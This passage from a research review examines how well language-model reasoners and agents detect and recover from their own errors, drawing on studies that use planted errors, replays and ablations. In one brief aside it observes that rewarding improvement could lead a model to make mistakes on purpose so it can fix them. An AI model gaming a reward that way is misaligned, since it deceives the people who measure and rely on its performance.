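Missing answers can also distort the rates. For Doubao, a ByteDance model, the researchers had 216 first answers but could pair only 132 with a final answer. In 40 of the other 84 runs, the first answer was right. If those 40 runs failed to finish because the model kept checking, leaving them out makes reflection look less harmful than it was.

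### What training on reflective text improves

Training on reflective text makes models better, even though reflection corrects few wrong answers. To investigate why, Kang and colleagues took long solutions that stated the right answer more than six times and made six training sets from them. In the first set, each solution ended after its first statement of the answer, in the second set after its second, and so on up to the sixth. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection covered only about half as many problems as the set with the least (3,405 against 6,754).

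Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned two ordinary models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on each version. With solutions written by Qwen3-8B, average accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the most reflective data than on the least reflective. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of these points (about 93%), and better correction of wrong answers for 0.3. With solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, the improvement was 3.8 points, with 2.65 (about 70%) from first answers and 1.15 from corrections. They suggest that long solutions show the model several ways to approach the same problem, which helps it solve new problems on the first try.

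In another experiment, they varied the share of training solutions that contained a real correction from none to all. Accuracy differed by no more than 1.7 points, with no consistent trend. Whatever the share, the trained models corrected a wrong answer at the next attempt only about 4% to 6% of the time, so the examples of correction evidently did not teach them to correct themselves.

Kang and colleagues found a similar result when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

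*Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in models that answer questions about videos. Reinforcement learning turned a negative net gain from reflection into a positive one, while first-answer accuracy stayed flat. The paper explains this with a short calculation. Final accuracy equals *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, which rearranges to

*c* + *a*(1 − *c* − *h*).

Suppose reflection corrects 40% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right answers wrong. Raising first-answer accuracy by one percentage point then raises final accuracy by only half a point, because reflection would have corrected some of those mistakes anyway. As a model gets better at correcting mistakes, a reward for the final answer becomes a weaker incentive to avoid making them.

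Rewarding the improvement itself would be worse. The net gain equals *c* − *a*(*c* + *h*), so it falls as first answers get better, and a model could get more reward by making a mistake first and then fixing it. Similarly, a developer who picks the model with the largest net gain may be picking the one with the worst first answers.

### Checks that repeat the answer

Much of the confirmatory text seems unnecessary. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies "self-affirmation reflections", which are passages that affirm what the model has just written, often after a correct step. A typical one begins with "wait", repeats the calculation and ends with "that's correct". The researchers used a language model to label the passages, and it was 80.6% accurate on 20 problems they had annotated by hand.

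Liu and colleagues noticed that models tended to be less certain about the first word of a self-affirmation than about that of other reflections. When they restarted a model from the same point, it sometimes continued the solution instead of checking it. So they blocked the word "wait" whenever the model gave it a probability below a chosen threshold. For one 7-billion-parameter model, a threshold of 0.7 shortened the output by 14.3%, while average accuracy went from 81.3% to 82.0%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, a threshold of 0.9 shortened the output by 8.4% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

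So the models did not need many of these passages, but they may still have needed reflection. A model that cannot write "wait" can start a check with another word, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that necessary reflections often remain for this reason. Kang and colleagues cut much more by stopping all reasoning after the first answer, and accuracy fell more.

To study what reflections contain, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) divided the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 into 277,534 steps in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* They labelled each step with one or more of 17 categories, mostly using a language model. Four of the categories are kinds of reflection: checking for errors, identifying the cause of a failure, considering what would have happened otherwise, and changing strategy. Checking was by far the most common. The model seldom identified why an attempt had failed before starting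 another.

Checking after a first answer helped very little in this study. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, but all five corrections concerned formatting. QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Results for the newer MiniMax-M2 were more favourable, since its correct solutions contained proportionally more checking than its incorrect ones. This is only a correlation, and the model still rarely diagnosed the cause of an error.

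Chen and colleagues also estimated how necessary each step was. They took a successful solution, replaced one step with an incompatible alternative and let the model continue from there several times. The step scored near 1 if the model usually went on to fail and near 0 if it usually succeeded anyway. On ten questions, the average score was 0.41. After the researchers pruned the solutions, the remaining steps averaged 0.88.

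They interpret the low scores as a sign of redundancy, but a low score could also mean that the step mattered and the model recovered from the damage, which would be a kind of self-correction. This recovery may not be visible in the text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that often reached the right answer even though their reasoning left an inserted error uncorrected. Counting visible reflections would miss these cases.

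### A million traces and a misleading average

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested the "aha moments" made famous by DeepSeek. They trained three fairly small models by reinforcement learning and saved copies, called checkpoints, during training. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle where the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one out. At each checkpoint, the models attempted every problem eight times at several settings of randomness, which produced more than a million traces.

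A trace counted as containing a "shift" if it had both a phrase such as "wait" or "this fails because" and a real change of plan. GPT-4o judged whether the plan had changed, and agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 examples. Pairs of annotators agreed only about 70% of the time, so the concept is not easy to apply. GPT-4o also saw only the first 4,096 characters of a trace, so it could miss late shifts in long traces.

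A formal "aha moment" had to meet three further conditions, which apply to a problem and a checkpoint, not to a single trace:

- At every earlier checkpoint, the model had nearly always failed the problem.
- At every earlier checkpoint, its traces for the problem had rarely contained a shift.
- At the current checkpoint, traces with a shift were right more often than traces in general.

Such moments were very rare. On mathematics at the most random setting, there were only 92 in 16,000 problem-checkpoint pairs, even with lenient thresholds.

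Some of these may be coincidences. In each of the five mathematics examples that the paper prints, only one of the eight attempts contained a shift, and that attempt was also the only one that was right. If shifts and right answers were unrelated, they would still fall on the same attempt one time in eight.

In one of the printed crossword examples, the model's self-correction repeats its instructions almost word for word. The clue is "Shoe liner at home on fish", and the model tries a wrong reading, re-evaluates and arrives at INSOLE. The instructions include the same clue as a worked example, with the same wrong path and re-evaluation. A reader who saw only the trace would probably take it for insight.

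Ordinary shifts appeared in 6.31% of all traces. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time and traces without one 16.44% of the time. This looks like strong evidence that shifts do harm, but most of the gap comes from the mixture of tasks:

| Task | Traces with a shift | Right, with a shift | Right, without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush Hour | about 45,800 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
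| Mathematics | about 8,500 | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Crosswords | about 1,000 | 20.1% | 9.6% |

About 83% of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which the model solved only about 75 times in 320,000 attempts, so shifts could hardly have lowered its accuracy there. If shifts had made no difference within any of the three tasks, traces with a shift would still have been right only about 5.2% of the time, because so many of them were Rush Hour traces. The uneven spread of shifts across tasks therefore accounts for about 11 of the 14 percentage points between 2.57% and 16.44%.

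The comparisons within each task are more informative. In mathematics, traces with a shift were right 18 percentage points less often than traces without one. Some of that gap arises because shifts are more common on hard problems, so d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also compared traces on the same problem. The gap shrank to about 8 points but remained statistically significant, and the two larger models showed gaps of about 8 and 5 points. For crosswords, traces with a shift were right 3 points more often in the same-problem comparison, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

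Even a same-problem comparison cannot show that shifts do harm, because a model may shift when an attempt is already going badly. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times. In 60 attempts it starts well, never shifts and gets the answer right. In the other 40 it starts badly. It shifts in 20 of these and gets five right, and the 20 without a shift all fail. Attempts with a shift are right 25% of the time and attempts without one 75% of the time, even though shifting did no harm. To measure correction, researchers would need to know whether each attempt was heading for a right or wrong answer before the shift. These results undermine the idea that a visible change of plan is a sign of success, but they do not provide a correction rate or a harm rate.

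The study's figures for DeepSeek-R1 are inconsistent. The main text gives a shift rate in mathematics of 0.00% to 0.25%, depending on the setting, but the tables give about 5%. The lower rate would mean at most ten shifted traces per setting, too few to compare with the others. The higher rate means about 200, of which 20% reached the right answer, compared with 54% of the other traces. Both accuracies are surprisingly low for this model, since Kang and colleagues measured 98.4% for a later version on MATH-500. The mathematics instructions set a 750-token limit, which may have kept DeepSeek-R1 from reasoning as it normally does.

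### Telling a model to reconsider

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had more success when they prompted the reconsideration themselves. After the model's first attempt, they queried it again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt changed 50,574 answers from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong.

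The paper's counts are detailed enough to work out both rates:

| Model and task | First answer right | Correction rate | Harm rate | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 23% | 23% | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 34% | 17% | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 22% | 37% | −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 7% | 62% | +0.5 |

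In mathematics, the smallest model had the largest net gain because two thirds of its first answers were wrong, even though it was as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. Qwen2.5-7B corrected a larger share of its wrong answers and spoiled a smaller share of its right ones, but it gained less because it had fewer mistakes to correct. In crosswords, the second attempt lost most of the right answers but still slightly increased their total number, because so few first answers were right. If a model that started with 90% right had the smallest model's mathematics rates, reconsidering every answer would lower its accuracy by about 18 percentage points.

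The paper reports no control in which the model made a second attempt without the sentence about reconsidering. Two independent attempts by one model produce, on average, as many repairs as spoiled answers, so ordinary variation could account for a large part of the 50,574 repairs. It cannot explain why repairs outnumbered spoiled answers by about 27,000, but a second pass might help for reasons unrelated to reconsidering. For example, if the model could see its first attempt, it had more room to finish a calculation that the token limit had cut short. A second pass with a neutral instruction would have separated these explanations.

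The gain was greater where the model had been uncertain, as measured by how evenly it spread probability over the possible next tokens. In a larger set of 464,000 mathematics attempts, accuracy rose by 15.4 points for the most uncertain fifth and by 5.8 points for the rest. Part of this difference comes from the uncertain attempts' lower initial accuracy, which was 19.7%, compared with 35.9% for the rest. When the researchers controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, uncertainty no longer clearly predicted success on the second attempt. The evidence is mixed, however, because a smaller test with three different wordings did find a clear link.

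Chen and colleagues tested a more elaborate prompt on 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the reasoning off just after that answer first appeared, then used instructions and examples to direct the model to identify the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The models reached the right answer in 43 cases (69.3%). This suggests that they could often have solved the problem, but that their usual checks were too shallow to find the mistake.

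The result cannot be compared directly with the correction rates above. The researchers tried the prompt only on answers they knew to be wrong, so they could not measure a harm rate, and the model may have inferred from an instruction to explain a failure that its answer was wrong. They also report no results for a plain retry from the same point. DeepSeek-R1 got 87% of the older competition problems in the study right. At that starting accuracy, a prompt that corrected 69% of the wrong answers would still lower overall accuracy if it made more than about 10% of the right answers wrong.

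### Why agents may do better or worse

Almost all these results concern intrinsic correction, in which the model has to find its mistake without new information. An agent acting in an environment often does get new information. When the simulator reports that the ball is not near the robot, the agent learns that its last action failed and something about why. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro say their study leaves open the question of interactions over several turns.

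Feedback can help even if it reveals only which attempts failed, because the agent can then leave the successful ones alone. If Qwen2.5-1.5B had reconsidered only its wrong answers in mathematics, it would have gained 15.8 points instead of 8.4, without getting any better at correcting them. With the same change, a model that starts with 90% right would gain about 2 points instead of losing 18. Low correction rates in mathematics are therefore poor predictors of how well an agent will recover from a rejected command, and recovery after an error message is weak evidence that the agent could have found the mistake without it.

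A model solving a mathematics problem can simply replace a wrong answer, but an agent that has pushed a box into a corner or deleted a file may be unable to undo the mistake. Many of an agent's mistakes also trigger no error message, since a simulator will usually carry out a legal action even if it serves a bad plan. And an agent may have no single "first answer" to compare with the final one, so researchers have to choose which event to count from, such as the first rejected command.

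Knowing that an attempt has failed isn't always enough either, as the *Reflexion* agent's lack of progress on WebShop illustrates.

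## Testing recovery with planted errors, replays and ablations

Ordinary runs only show how an agent recovers from the errors it happens to make. A strong model makes fewer errors than a weak one, and its errors tend to be harder to undo. Suppose two models both recover from 70% of slips, such as a mistyped name, and from 10% of misunderstandings of the task. On the same tasks, the weak model makes 80 slips and 20 misunderstandings and recovers from 58 of its 100 errors. The strong model makes 10 slips and 20 misunderstandings and recovers from 9 of 30. The strong model provides far fewer recoveries to quote, and its recovery rate is about half the weak model's (30% against 58%), although it is equally good at recovering from each kind of error.

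In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) catalogued 1,403 real errors in 1,259 runs by agents that operate desktop programs and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without outside help. In 172 of these recoveries (24%), the annotators could not identify any moment when the agent noticed the error.

Three of the agents worked on the same pool of desktop tasks. The first made 1.9 errors per run and recovered from 46% of them, the second made 1.0 and recovered from 66%, and the third made 0.8 and recovered from 61%. The third agent may be slightly worse at recovering than the second, or its errors may have been harder to recover from. Finding out which requires giving the agents the same errors.

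### Planted errors and the cues that come with them

Researchers can insert a mistake into a run and let the model continue. Every model then faces the same problem, and the researchers know what a correct repair looks like.

In *Collision- and Reachability-Aware Multi-Robot Control with Grounded LLM Planners*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models to direct robot arms that move boxes across a grid. Each model first imitated worked examples and then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded plans that a simulator could carry out without collisions. To see whether the second stage had changed the reasoning, the researchers inserted a colliding move into a half-finished trace, added the words "Collision Check" and let the model continue. In the printed examples, the model that had gone through reinforcement learning found the collision and attributed it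 to overlapping paths and a shared target position, while the version without that stage missed it.

The cue reveals both when to check and what kind of fault to look for. It also closely resembles "Collision Checks", a heading in the worked examples, so those examples had already shown the models what comes after it. The test can therefore show whether a model checks accurately when prompted, but not whether it would check without prompting.

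A fuller test would include the colliding move without the cue, to see whether the model detects the collision unprompted, and the cue without a colliding move, to see whether it reports a collision that didn't happen. It would also need many insertions, since Ji and colleagues present theirs as a qualitative analysis.

In their larger model's traces, reinforcement learning raised the average number of collision checks from 7.4 to 8.2, as counted by GPT-4o, while the success rate rose from 45% to 87%. The increase in checking is probably too small to explain the improvement by itself, which is a reason to test the accuracy of the checks properly.

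### Whether models treat inserted errors as their own

A planted error is useful only if models react to it roughly as they would to their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests one part of this by placing the same error either in the model's earlier output or in the user's message. In the paper's illustration, the model accepts 3 as the answer to "1 + 1" when that answer appears in its own earlier output, but objects when the user gives it. The model evidently knows the right answer, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why it accepts the wrong one. Agents may likewise react differently to a mistake planted in their own earlier reasoning than to one planted in a document they read.

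Yang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Med-REFL*, compared natural and artificial errors in medical exam questions. One set contained 500 poor reasoning steps that Llama 3.1-8B had produced itself. The other contained 500 faulty opening steps that a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, had written to mislead. The researchers made Llama and a medical reasoning model, Huatuo-o1, continue from these steps. They tested each model in its original form, after extra training on reasoning, and after training on both reasoning and reflection:

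| Model | Right answers after Llama's flawed steps | Right answers after Gemini's planted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, original | 27.5% | 14.6% |
| with reasoning training | 25.5% | 11.6% |
| with reflection training as well | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| Huatuo-o1, original | 46.2% | 25.9% |
| with reasoning training | 45.0% | 24.6% |
| with reflection training as well | 56.9% | 30.5% |

All six versions recovered much less often from the planted errors. Gemini's errors may have been worse, so this does not show that models react differently to errors from outside. But the three versions of each model ranked in the same order on both sets. In this experiment, planted errors were a good indication of which training helped, even though they gave a poor estimate of how often a model recovers.

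The position of the error also matters. In another test, Yang and colleagues took completed wrong answers and added a sentence beginning "Wait!" that told the model to rethink. With reflection training, Huatuo-o1 changed its answer about 14% of the time, and about 21% of those changes were right, so it corrected only about 3% of the wrong answers. The model had already failed these questions, so they were probably harder, but it also had a finished argument for the wrong answer in its context.

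Training results give a stronger reason for caution, because they show that a model can learn to repair planted errors without becoming good at repairing its own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognize and correct them. This brought no significant improvement even on simple tasks. The models were markedly worse at correcting their own errors than the planted ones, even though the planted errors covered the same kinds of mistakes well. Even when a model caught its own error, it often made the same mistake again.

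### Replaying a run from the point where it stalled

Replay avoids artificial errors by letting an agent get into trouble by itself. Researchers then restore the exact state it was in and continue from there several times under different conditions. *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a good template, although it tested world-model planners, not language models. Like the block-pushing planners described earlier, these planners pick the movements whose predicted results seem closest to the goal. They can get stuck behind a wall because every short plan for going round it starts by moving away from the goal. Zhao and colleagues added a memory that penalizes plans that lead back to places the planner has already visited.

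Their test of this memory has five steps:

1. Define a trap. The planner counts as trapped if its best distance to the goal has improved by less than 5% of the starting distance over a set number of steps, from 10 to 50 depending on the task.
2. Collect the first lasting trap from each ordinary run that has enough steps left, and draw 40 at random for each of four tasks.
3. Replay the recorded actions until the planner is well inside the trap, and confirm that the physical state matches the original.
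4. Continue from that state without the memory, with it, and with a random cost of the same average size and spread. Use the same random seeds in each condition.
5. Count an escape if the planner gets clearly closer to the goal than it had been when the trap began, or solves the task, within a time limit.

The random cost is there because any disturbance might shake a stuck planner loose. The researchers fixed the conditions, outcomes and sample sizes before the main runs and reported all four tasks. FourRoom and AntMaze involve finding a way around walls, while Push-T and Cube involve moving objects:

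| Task | Escaped: no memory | Escaped: memory | Escaped: random cost | Reached goal: no memory | Reached goal: memory | Reached goal: random cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourRoom | 53% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 38% | 5% |
| AntMaze | 54% | 68% | 53% | 3% | 7% | 3% |
| Push-T | 70% | 74% | 55% | 33% | 29% | 25% |
| Cube | 23% | 19% | 24% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Over all 160 traps, a planner that was still trapped was about 1.45 times as likely to escape at any given moment if it had the memory. Comparing outcomes within each trap, the odds of reaching the goal were 2.8 times as high with the memory, though the average success rate rose only from about 15% to 19%. The benefit came from the two navigation tasks. The random cost did not help, so the memory must do more than disturb the plans.

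The planners escaped from half the traps even without the memory, so a single escape with the memory would have been weak evidence that it helped.

The same protocol would work for a language-model agent, but the researchers would also have to restore the text in its context. They would need many stalls as well as repeated continuations. A hundred continuations of one run show very precisely how the agent behaves in that situation, but a claim about the agent in general requires a sample of situations. 160 traps with two continuations per condition would therefore be much more useful.

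### Errors that surface long after the agent makes them

A stall is fairly easy to detect because progress stops, but many mistakes on a computer let the agent continue. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to repeat a user's usual restaurant order. It failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on, and the error became evident only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

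Hu and colleagues built a benchmark from such failures. They combined existing office and household tasks into long workflows on a simulated personal computer that needed values from one application in another. Because they knew the correct value at every step, they could trace a failed run back to its root cause, which was the earliest action that the agent did not undo and without which it could still have completed the task. Experts repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes. The researchers then replayed each run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the root cause.

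This produced 2,250 states from 619 failed runs by six agents on 100 tasks. The median delay before an error became evident was 17 steps. Of the 602 errors that became evident, 60% became evident only at the last step of the run.

Each agent took over from its own failures, received the recorded history without a warning, and had up to 100 more steps. A model judge read its first reasoning passages after the takeover and decided whether it had recognized a problem in the earlier work. The ranges below cover the six takeover points:

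| Agent | States from its own failures | Success from a clean start | Noticed the error | Completed the task in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 85.0% | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 68.9% | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 66.9% | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 18.1% | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 9.2% | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% |
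| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 5.1% | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% |

Kimi-K3 completed about two thirds of the original tasks from a clean start but seldom detected its own errors. OpenCUA-72B detected its errors more often but completed hardly any of the tasks. Hu and colleagues conclude that success from a clean start does not reliably predict whether a model will detect its errors.

Each agent faced different errors, so the comparison between agents still has the problem described at the start of this section. GPT 5.5 failed so rarely that it supplied only 69 states, about a dozen for each takeover point. The takeover points are not directly comparable either. The later ones include only failures that stayed hidden until then, and by the last one the screenshot of the original mistake was no longer in the agent's context.

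Averaged over the six agents, runs that recognized the error succeeded only slightly more often than runs that did not (15.6% versus 12.2%). Both rates are too high to match the three-run results in the table if success was defined the same way, so only the gap between them is informative. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed errors most often five steps after the root cause, in 44% of cases, but completed none of those tasks. Agents often identified a problem but left the affected files or records unchanged, or repaired only some of the consequences.

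Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 runs that began with a real failure and ended in a verified recovery. They then started the trained and untrained versions from the same states, so both faced the same errors. On average, the trained version detected 35.2% of the errors, up from 19.9%, but it completed only 1.9% of the tasks, up from 0.2%. Training on the same amount of text from successful runs raised detection only to 23.6%, so the larger gain depended on the content of the recovery runs. That content taught the model to detect errors much more than to repair them completely.

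### Removing feedback or re-planning

An ablation removes one part of an agent and measures how much performance drops. In an early example from *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark for household tasks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 65.2% to 77.4% with re-planning. Such a gain is hard to interpret because re-planning gives an agent both new information and another attempt.

The benefit also varies with the environment. In the robot-arm study, Ji and colleagues compared writing the whole plan in advance with choosing one step at a time after seeing the boxes' new positions. In a simple two-dimensional grid, OpenAI's o4-mini did about equally well either way, succeeding 37% of the time when it planned in advance and 35% when it went step by step. In a more realistic three-dimensional simulator, it succeeded 11% of the time when it planned in advance and 33% when it went step by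 step. Fresh observations probably help more when the model cannot easily predict what its actions will do. Removing the written reasoning had a clearer effect in the simple grid, where the researchers' smaller model reached a 39% success rate after reinforcement learning when trained to output only plans, compared with 58% when it also wrote out its reasoning.

In *Recover, Don't Just Continue*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026) changed only the feedback a model received after a failure in a household simulator, keeping the model, images and available actions the same. Repeating that the action had failed helped little. Stating the cause raised the success rates of three models from 22% to 28%, from 20% to 27% and from 20% to 24%. The models could make some use of a correct diagnosis, but most attempts still failed.

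The same paper shows how much an ablation's result depends on its baseline. Pan and colleagues trained a model to judge whether a robot had completed a subtask, explain any failure and propose a repair. GPT-5.5 then used this advice to write the robot's next program. Training the adviser raised average success over ten sets of tasks by 13.9 percentage points, from 55.0% to 68.9%, with GPT-5.5, the robot functions and the execution budget held fixed. But GPT-5.5 averaged 65.2% when it corrected itself, so the trained adviser's gain over self-correction was 3.7 points. Most of the 13.9 points made up for the untrained adviser's bad advice.

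In tests on a real robot arm, the success rate rose from 45% to 62% with one control model and from 51% to 70% with another, over 100 trials per condition. The adviser could make the robot repeat an interrupted subtask, so part of this gain may come from extra attempts.

*Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) isolates the effect of diagnosis more tightly. It compares two versions of a system that restarts failed household tasks from the beginning with a recovery strategy. Both versions have the same first attempts, success check and limit on how many strategies they can chain together, but one first diagnoses the failure to narrow the strategies it searches. Success rates were statistically indistinguishable, but the version with diagnosis searched a space one tenth the size. Measuring success alone would therefore have shown no benefit from diagnosis, although the benefit might have been large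 under a tight search budget.

### A design that separates the stages of recovery

An agent can complete a task even if it recovers poorly from errors. In *ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark for agents that call several tools in parallel, every model's plans completed at least 89% of tasks in later rounds. The models were fairly good at locating errors, but they were poor at updating their plans precisely and wasted many calls. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *BenchTrace*, arguing that tests for agents that learn from past failures can't measure the quality of an agent's reflection by task scores alone.

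A better experiment would start by running several agents on the same tasks and drawing, say, 200 states at random from their failed runs, by a rule fixed in advance. It would add 200 states in which nothing has gone wrong. Every model under test would continue from all 400, and the researchers would record four outcomes separately:

- **Detection:** the agent identifies a problem in the earlier work. The error-free states give the rate of false alarms.
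- **Diagnosis:** the cause it names matches the known one.
- **Plan change:** the actions it carries out differ from those it had planned, and they address the cause.
- **Goal:** the simulator confirms that the task is complete.

These outcomes show where recovery breaks down but not how much each weakness costs. To measure that, the researchers would continue from each faulty state under five conditions, giving the agent progressively more help. The success rates here are invented:

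| Condition | What the agent receives | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-budget retry | A neutral instruction to continue | 30% |
| Reflection | An instruction to review its work | 33% |
| Error notice | A warning that something earlier is wrong | 42% |
| Cause | A description of the mistake | 60% |
| Corrected plan | The actions that would complete the task | 85% |

In this example, reflection raises the recovery rate by 3 points and a warning raises it by 9 more. Failure to detect errors therefore accounts for fewer failed recoveries than failure to diagnose them (18 points) or to plan a repair (25). In the remaining 15% of cases, the agent fails even with the right plan. The division is approximate because a hint can help with more than one stage. For instance, a description of the mistake often suggests the remedy.

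The retry condition needs the same total number of tokens and actions as the reflection condition, because matching them can reverse the result. Suppose a plain attempt succeeds 20% of the time and reflection uses as many tokens as three plain attempts. If the agent can tell when it has failed and start again from the same state, three independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A reflective agent that succeeds 40% of the time would do twice as well as a single attempt but worse than three attempts using the same number of tokens.

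Two earlier comparisons had controls of this kind. Hong and colleagues gave their agent without reflection three times as many steps, but it did no better. Zhao and colleagues gave planners without a memory four times as many candidate plans to consider. Planners with a memory did at least as well in seven of eight settings, with no more than 1.5 times the original computation.

Researchers should also report which of the four outcomes occur together in individual runs. If an agent often reaches the goal with no sign that it detected the error, as in the 172 silent recoveries that Duan and colleagues found, its written reflections are a poor guide to its ability to recover. If it often detects the error and names the cause but then carries out the old plan, more reflection is unlikely to help.

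## Turning trajectories into counts that can be compared

An experiment on recovery can produce hundreds or thousands of runs, which researchers have to reduce to counts before they can compare two agents. A program can take some counts from the record of actions and error messages, such as the number of times an agent repeats a command. Other counts, such as how often an agent correctly names the cause of a failure, require someone to read the text and judge. Both kinds need checking, because programs don't account for context and readers disagree.

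### Loops, repeated errors and steps to recovery

The simplest measure of getting stuck is the loop rate. For a run of *T* steps, *Defining AI Agents* gives it as

loop rate = 1 − (number of distinct actions or states ÷ *T*),

averaged over runs. Zhang and colleagues' repetition rate for household robots is the same calculation applied to places. The compendium describes the loop rate as repetition "without progress", but nothing in the formula tests for progress.

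In the successful ball-to-sofa run, the robot attempted eight actions, five of them distinct, so its loop rate was 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. Two of the three repeats were wasted, namely the second trip to the TV stand and the second attempt to pick up the ball there. The third, at table 1, succeeded but still counts toward the loop rate.

The loop rate also depends on how many actions the environment offers. An agent that can only move left, right, up or down has at most four distinct actions, so over 20 steps its loop rate is at least 0.8 even if it takes the shortest route. Counting distinct states avoids this problem but still misses aimless wandering through new places. A stricter rule would count a repeat only when the agent takes the same action in the same state. Under that rule, the only repeat in the eight-step ball run is the second failed pick-up at the TV stand.

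A repeated-error rate, the share of errors that the agent follows with the same error, better matches most claims about self-correction. Calculating it requires deciding how far ahead to look. The ball run contains two rejected pick-ups. The rate is zero if only the next action counts, because the robot issued a movement command after each rejection, but one in two if the next attempt to pick up the ball counts.

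*SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ten leading models repeated errors. The models used camera images to move virtual bricks and puzzle pieces through tight spaces. When a piece hit an obstacle, the simulator stopped it, returned it to its last valid position and sent the model a picture with the point of contact marked in colour. Even so, GPT-6 Astra collided again on the next turn after 44% of its collisions, the lowest rate of the ten models. The highest rate was 71%.

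The model with the lowest rate did not solve the most tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% of the 44 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 84%. Claude Opus 5.5 also had far fewer collisions, 1.8 per task compared with 4.9, and those may have been the hardest to resolve.

The 44% repeat rate needs a baseline. GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.9 collisions in 37.1 turns, so roughly 13% of its turns included one. A collision was thus more than three times as likely just after another collision as on an average turn. The model could be failing to use the feedback, or most collisions could come from a few difficult tasks on which almost any move is risky. Comparing each run's repeat rate with its overall collision rate would help separate these explanations.

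Some repeated collisions are also deliberate. In one task, a ring had to travel along a wire hidden behind a screen, which the models could locate partly by bumping into it. Shi and colleagues compare two runs in which the models treated each blocked move as a measurement. Claude Opus 5.5 solved the task in 34 turns with 15 collisions. Qwen 3.8 Max misread the slope of the wire and reversed the rule for interpreting contacts. It collided 93 times and got less than halfway. Counting collisions doesn't distinguish deliberate probing from mistakes, so the researchers also had to read the runs. Reading these two runs alone would not have shown them that every model tested often collides twice in a row.

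Steps to recovery counts the steps between an error and its repair. In the ball run, the first rejected pick-up came at step 2 and the successful one at step 6, so recovery took four steps. Averaging this count over runs can mislead because the average leaves out runs that never recover. Suppose one agent recovers from nine errors in ten, typically after six steps, while another recovers from three in ten, typically after two. The second agent would look better on the average despite repairing far fewer errors. Reporting the share of errors repaired within 5, 10 and 20 steps avoids this, because unrepaired errors stay in the denominator.

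Shi and colleagues also used fixed rules to sort 227 failed runs. They called a run a collision loop if at least 40% of its turns included collisions, and an observation loop if at least 60% of its actions only moved the camera. By these rules, 46% of the failed runs were loops. The share ranged from 26% to 62% under other thresholds they tried. Anyone can reproduce such a figure from the logs, but it depends heavily on the thresholds, so they were right to publish the range.

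The same paper shows a successful run in which GPT-6 Astra passed a shape through a series of walls. The model moved the camera 69 times and the piece 17 times, so 80% of its actions were camera moves. If it had run out of turns well short of the goal, the rule would have labelled those camera moves an observation loop.

### Writing rules for readers

For behaviours that a program can't recognize, researchers use a coding scheme, a set of written rules for labelling runs. A sound procedure has seven steps:

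1. Draw a random sample of runs from every model, including successful runs.
2. Read them and draft categories for what happens.
3. Write a rule for each category that says what evidence the record must contain, with examples that qualify and examples that don't.
4. Have at least two people label the same runs independently, without knowing which model produced them.
5. Measure how often they agree, revise the unclear rules and test them on fresh runs.
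6. Freeze the scheme.
7. Label new runs and use only these for the final comparison.

The last two steps guard against a scheme that fits only the runs it was based on. Hiding the model's name matters because a reader who expects the new model to reflect is more likely to label an ambiguous sentence as a reflection.

Broad categories such as "reflects well" give readers too much freedom. It helps to divide recovery into questions that each have an answer in the record. For an agent whose command has just failed, a scheme might ask:

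| Question | Evidence needed for "yes" | Answer for plan 2 of the ball run |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text re-examine the failure? | A reference to the specific command or its result | Yes |
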